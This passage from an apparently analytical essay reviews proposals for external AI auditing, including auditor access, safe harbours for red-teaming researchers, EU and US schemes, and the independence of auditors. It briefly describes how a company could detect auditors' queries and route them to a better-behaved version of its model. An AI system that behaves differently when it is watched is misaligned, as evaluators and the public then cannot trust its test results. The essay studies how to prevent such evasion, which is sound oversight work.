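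1. NIST designs an interface that sets how a model receives photographs and returns results.
2. The company makes its model work through that interface.
3. The model receives test photographs and returns its judgement of which faces match.
4. NIST compares the answers with the people's true identities and calculates error rates, which it can break down by group.

NIST learns how often the model fails without needing its code or training data. For other AI systems, Raji and colleagues would also have auditors vetted and their access limited to the scope of the audit. Access is not enough, though, since NIST had it for years before using it to look for demographic differences.

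"Outsider Oversight" says little about who should control the channel, which may matter as much as having one. NIST designed its own, while social scientists who relied on Facebook for data faced delays, incomplete releases and no proper guide to what the data meant. Auditees can also behave better when they know they are being watched. At 205 English hospitals, patients reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. An AI company that recognised an auditor's queries could send them to a better-behaved version of its model, so auditors should also test the product unannounced, through ordinary accounts.

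Testing a model's inputs and outputs can show that it treats groups differently but may not show why. In the survey, 74% of all respondents disagreed that bias audits can ignore a system's code and methodology. Only 33% of in-house auditors and 38% of auditors with no contract disagreed. Many auditors may therefore think output tests are enough for bias audits.

Auditing generative AI, which produces text or images, requires more access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers often need a version of the model that won't change during the study, and access to the model as it was before the developer trained it to behave acceptably. Otherwise, when a chatbot blocks a harmful request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

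The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI goes some way towards this. Signatories whose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk promise free access for an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators. The evaluators can test the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, and can read the models' written reasoning where it exists. A company can provide access through an interface or on its premises, but need not provide it if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

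Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They report that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

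### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act now has the closest working equivalent of the paper's sequence of vetting, then access. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules in the Digital Services Act*, 2026). National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, vet the researchers and send the platform a reasoned request for the data. The European Commission (2025) piloted the procedure with several coordinators and researchers.

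A separate rule covers data that is already public, which researchers apply for directly to the platform. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers must consider whether public data would be enough before they seek vetted status.

Under this system, a public authority makes the request, so a researcher doesn't depend on the platform's goodwill as the social scientists at Facebook did. But the system has started slowly. Regulators met the platforms on 19 May 2026, more than six months after applications opened, to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that still hinder the research.

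The scheme is also narrower than what Raji and colleagues propose. It covers research into systemic risks at the largest platforms and search engines, so it would not help someone who wanted to audit a hiring tool like HireVue's.

### Retaliation and safe harbours

Auditors who work without permission risk legal action. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI served subpoenas on civil society watchdogs. Raji and colleagues report all three cases and add that companies can obstruct auditors without going to court, for example through paywalls or restrictive terms of service.

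Their remedy is weak by comparison. They suggest that professional standards could help set limited conditions for auditor liability. But such standards bind the profession's members, and companies and courts don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. The paper describes how an auditor could lose a credential for misconduct, but proposes no penalty for a company that retaliates.

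US anti-hacking law had already begun to move in auditors' favour. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and researchers feared that breaking a website's terms of service would count as unauthorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly and held that a police officer had not broken it by misusing a database he was entitled to search. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

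These changes left gaps. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said that courts were still divided and that the Act "constantly hangs as a specter" over the work. The Justice Department's policy concerns criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only security research, so a test for racial bias may not qualify. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research law, called for legal protection that explicitly covers research into problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

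Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies fill the gaps themselves by making two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers under anti-hacking law or the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, would allow appeals and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

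The technical promise matters because a company can end a study of its chatbot by closing the researcher's account. The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The evidence comes from the authors' own circle, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research. It therefore doesn't establish how common suspensions were.

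The safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues depends on how a researcher behaves, whereas the protections in "Outsider Oversight" would come through a profession's standards. An unaccredited journalist could therefore qualify for the safe harbour by following the rules, which would avoid much of the problem of exclusion. However, the company must not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies in 2024. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or that an independent body review suspensions afterwards. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some research on model safety after it saw an early draft of the proposal.

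Even when a company honours its voluntary safe harbour, researchers can still face criminal charges, for instance over illegal images that a model produces during a test. Researchers also need to know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the 2024 workshop that this was unclear when a flaw in one developer's model also affected the companies that built products on it. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure, including a process for deciding whether a reported problem is a flaw.

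The EU's *Code of Practice* turned part of this into a formal commitment. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. To keep that protection, evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not deliberately use confidential user data unlawfully, and they delete any they come across.
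- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

This is much more specific than anything in "Outsider Oversight". But the company sets the criteria for which evaluators get access, and the promise may not cover people it has not chosen. The researchers at New York University and AlgorithmWatch were in that position.

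Employees who report problems need a different kind of protection. Outside auditors fear a lawsuit or a closed account, but employees fear dismissal, which a promise not to sue over unauthorised access does not prevent. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. The EU has a Whistleblower Directive, but the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter consider current protections inadequate. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call for a dedicated channel for reporting AI problems anonymously to the EU's AI Office.

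Auditors can check whether a company protects employees who speak up, though only 24% of the auditors surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* did so. Employees can help auditors decide where to look. In US aviation, workers can make protected disclosures to an office of the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether to investigate.

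## How the proposal was received and how recent audit schemes measure up

The clearest evidence that policymakers used "Outsider Oversight" comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecoms policy. In 2023 it asked the public how to hold AI developers to account and received more than 1,400 comments. Goodman (2024) set out the agency's conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* and cited "Outsider Oversight" at least four times. The citations support accrediting auditors, using professional standards to protect them from retaliation, avoiding the vagueness of ESG certificates and copying the FDA's database of adverse events.

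None of those four citations concerns who should choose and pay the auditor. The report lists "audit oversight boards, similar to the PCAOB" among its ideas from financial auditing, but it attributes them to the public comments and doesn't cite the paper there. The PCAOB is an obvious model, so the commenters could easily have thought of it themselves.

Goodman also recommended mandatory independent evaluation for some high-risk AI systems, and suggested that the government keep registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. The audit registry closely resembles the one proposed in the paper. But the report's recommendations were not binding, and the Biden executive order it built on has since been rescinded.

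The paper's influence on California is harder to judge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor on regulating the most capable AI models. Daniel Ho was a senior adviser to the project and Inioluwa Deborah Raji belonged to its writing group, but the reference list doesn't include their 2022 paper. The report shares several of the paper's ideas, including incident reporting and legal protection for outside evaluators. It also calls for companies to disclose whether they paid an evaluator and whether they restricted what the evaluator could publish. Ho and Raji may have brought some of these ideas with them, but all of them had other advocates. For example, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a legal safe harbour for evaluators.

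The California report also uses the terms differently. It calls hired contractors second parties and values third parties for having no commercial or contractual ties to developers, so its third-party evaluators are those the 2022 paper calls external.

### Whether audits are feasible, and who should do them

The California report's reference list does include a later article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), led by Neel Guha, whose co-authors include Raji, Honigsberg and Ho. The article examines four popular proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

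Guha and colleagues warn of two kinds of misalignment. A rule may not match the harm it is meant to address, or it may serve one public value at the expense of another. An audit for racial bias, for instance, needs data on people's race, which a company trying to protect privacy may have avoided collecting. They also ask which agency would enforce a rule, how to stop its scope from growing and what standard an auditor would apply when experts disagree.

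Guha and colleagues take a more sceptical position than "Outsider Oversight" does. The 2022 paper is mostly about how to make audits work, while they also ask whether an audit is the right remedy. If a company discriminates mainly in its interviews, a perfectly independent audit of its screening software will do little to reduce that discrimination.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and others, compares auditing in nine industries to work out when the state should do the auditing itself, a question the 2022 paper mostly leaves open. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved when the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. For advanced AI, this applies to safety tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's security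 and management, or test a model through its inputs and outputs alone.

Raji and colleagues argued that government agencies lack the capacity to inspect AI systems. Stein and colleagues treat that capacity as something a government can build, and estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Their comparison can't show which arrangements work best, and neither can the table of thirteen schemes in "Outsider Oversight".

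### A PCAOB for frontier AI

The later proposal most like the paper's oversight board is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could punish bad auditors by revoking their accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Safe harbours would protect good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow established best practices.

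Many of these features are in the 2022 paper too, but the two proposals have different purposes. Raji and colleagues were mainly concerned with people an AI product might harm, and wanted narrow audits that journalists and public interest groups could carry out.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies that develop frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination is not a separate category. The intended readers of the results include investors, insurers, users and policymakers.

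The case for the wider scope is that some dangers never show up in a product. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before release, or store it so carelessly that someone steals it. An outsider with an ordinary account can't discover either problem. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give auditors confidential access to models, training processes, governance records and staff. The company's board would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

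So broad an audit could become as vague as the ESG certificates that Raji and colleagues criticised. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this with four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a fuller look at the company as a whole. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
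- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels are a sensible answer, but they also show how far the proposal is from being usable. Even if an audit met the near-term goal, the company could still have seriously misled its auditor.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer held. The 2022 paper has no such mechanism, so its registry could easily fill with accurate summaries of software no longer in use.

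The two proposals are closer on money. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. But they say only that alternatives to payment by the auditee should be "urgently explored", which is weaker than the central fund Raji and colleagues suggested. Some of the Brundage paper's authors also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger audit market.

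### The five design questions applied to three schemes

Governments have meanwhile adopted audit schemes, and more may follow. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Illinois and New York were considering bills in 2025 that would require annual third-party audits of frontier AI companies. Three existing schemes differ widely on the paper's five design questions.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using much the same ratio as HireVue.

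The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines since 2023. The audits check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, and are separate from the Act's scheme for giving researchers access to data.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

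In the table, "not specified" in the last column means that the commitments Reuters reported don't answer the question.

| Design question | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act audits | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Certain hiring and promotion tools; yearly bias test by sex, race and ethnicity | Very large platforms and search engines; yearly check of compliance with the Act | Six companies, voluntarily; scope of audit not specified |
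| Independence | Employer or software vendor chooses and pays; auditor may not have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company; rotation not specified | Platform chooses and pays; no related non-audit services for 12 months before and after; ten-year limit on the same auditor | Companies hire the auditor; other rules not specified |
| Privileges | Not specified | Access to relevant data and premises | Not specified |
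| Professional standards | City rules set the calculations; qualifications not specified | Auditor must have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics | Minimum standards for companies' internal controls due by 31 January 2027; auditor qualifications not specified |
| Action after the audit | Employer publishes a summary before using the tool; no duty to act on the results | Platform publishes the report and must respond to any recommendations | Not specified |

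In all three schemes, the auditee's side chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement Raji and colleagues warned about most. None uses a central fund or lets a regulator assign the auditor, and none has a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work.

New York's law requires an independent auditor, so Raji and colleagues were not quite right in 2022 to cite it as an example of policy that assumes companies will audit themselves. In the paper's terms, the audits the law requires are third-party but not external, much like ORCAA's audit of HireVue.

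Few employers have published the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the notices the law requires from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply because a human still made the decision, a judgment that nobody outside the company could easily check. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because outsiders can learn so little from the absence of a report.

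The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that New York City's law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. This complicates the advice in "Outsider Oversight" to keep audits narrow. That advice is about what the auditor checks, and New York did roughly what the paper recommends, since the city's calculations are far more precise than "Is there bias?" But the law covered too few tools and let employers decide whether their own were covered. A legislator could keep the narrow test and extend it to every tool that scores or ranks applicants.

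The city's enforcement relied on complaints, and its record bears out another of the paper's concerns, that people can't complain about an algorithm they don't know about. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The registry in "Outsider Oversight" would have helped by letting inspectors compare a list of employers using the software with a list of completed audits.

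The Digital Services Act addresses more of the paper's warnings. Its auditors have a legal right to see what they need, and the 12-month waiting period after an audit makes future consulting work less tempting. A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive report has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't.

Strict independence rules can leave too few auditors, however. Goodman cites the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, which warned that few organisations were ready for audits of this size and that many likely candidates already had ties to the industry. Relaxing the rules would add auditors, but they would be the ones with those ties.

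The White House Accord is too new to judge by results, but companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are ready. A company could therefore choose an auditor, and perhaps agree the terms, before anyone knows what the auditor should check. ORCAA was in a similar position with HireVue. The Accord would avoid this problem if the later standards also bound auditors already hired.

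### The 2026 dispute over rules for auditors

The Accord has intensified an argument about who should regulate AI auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from a rule requiring accredited auditors. The article discloses this.

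Accounting firms had already made similar arguments. In its comments to the NTIA, PwC called financial reporting "the gold standard" for policymakers to follow. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, wanted professional licences, ethical standards and independent quality control for AI auditors. Large accounting firms, unlike small research groups, already have much of what such rules would require.

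Their interest is a reason to look closely at which rules they want, because entry requirements mostly keep out a firm's competitors, while inspections would expose its own mistakes. They may still be right, and the evidence from financial auditing supports inspecting auditors. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, went further than most by proposing that auditors be liable for false assurances.

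Other commenters opposed compulsory audits altogether. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers' personnel departments, said hiring tools should not face them yet because no mature standards existed. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", although a group working on AI certification called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing the system. The opponents are also interested parties. The lack of standards is a real problem, but it is a better reason to start by auditing compliance with existing law than to have no audits.

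The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on how evaluators are paid and chosen. It points out that AI companies' safety claims still rest on their own evaluations or those of assessors they picked, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Of the 2026 proposals, this is the closest to the central fund in "Outsider Oversight". But the Gujarat experiment offers little support for the clearinghouse if companies could still choose their evaluators.

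The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sets eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It worries most that a badly designed system could overlook the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It applies this concern to proposals ranging from audits of a single use to private bodies that certify models and assessors placed inside AI companies. Its companion overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. Accreditation won't solve that by itself, since an honest and well-qualified auditor can still run a poor test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related concern that companies' promises to let evaluators in are worth little unless that access produces useful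 results.

Evaluators have also started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions leave large gaps. The check on employment doesn't cover evaluators who recently worked for the company being evaluated, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. The rules require disclosure when a competitor owns an evaluator, but they don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

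Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The story is a test of the rules, not evidence that any real evaluator has softened a report for such reasons.

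His most important objection is that an evaluator who takes no money from an AI company still needs its permission to test the next model, and may fear losing access after a harsh report. Neither a central fund nor a ban on consulting would remove that pressure. A legal right of access would remove at least some of it, and so would having someone other than the company choose the next evaluator.
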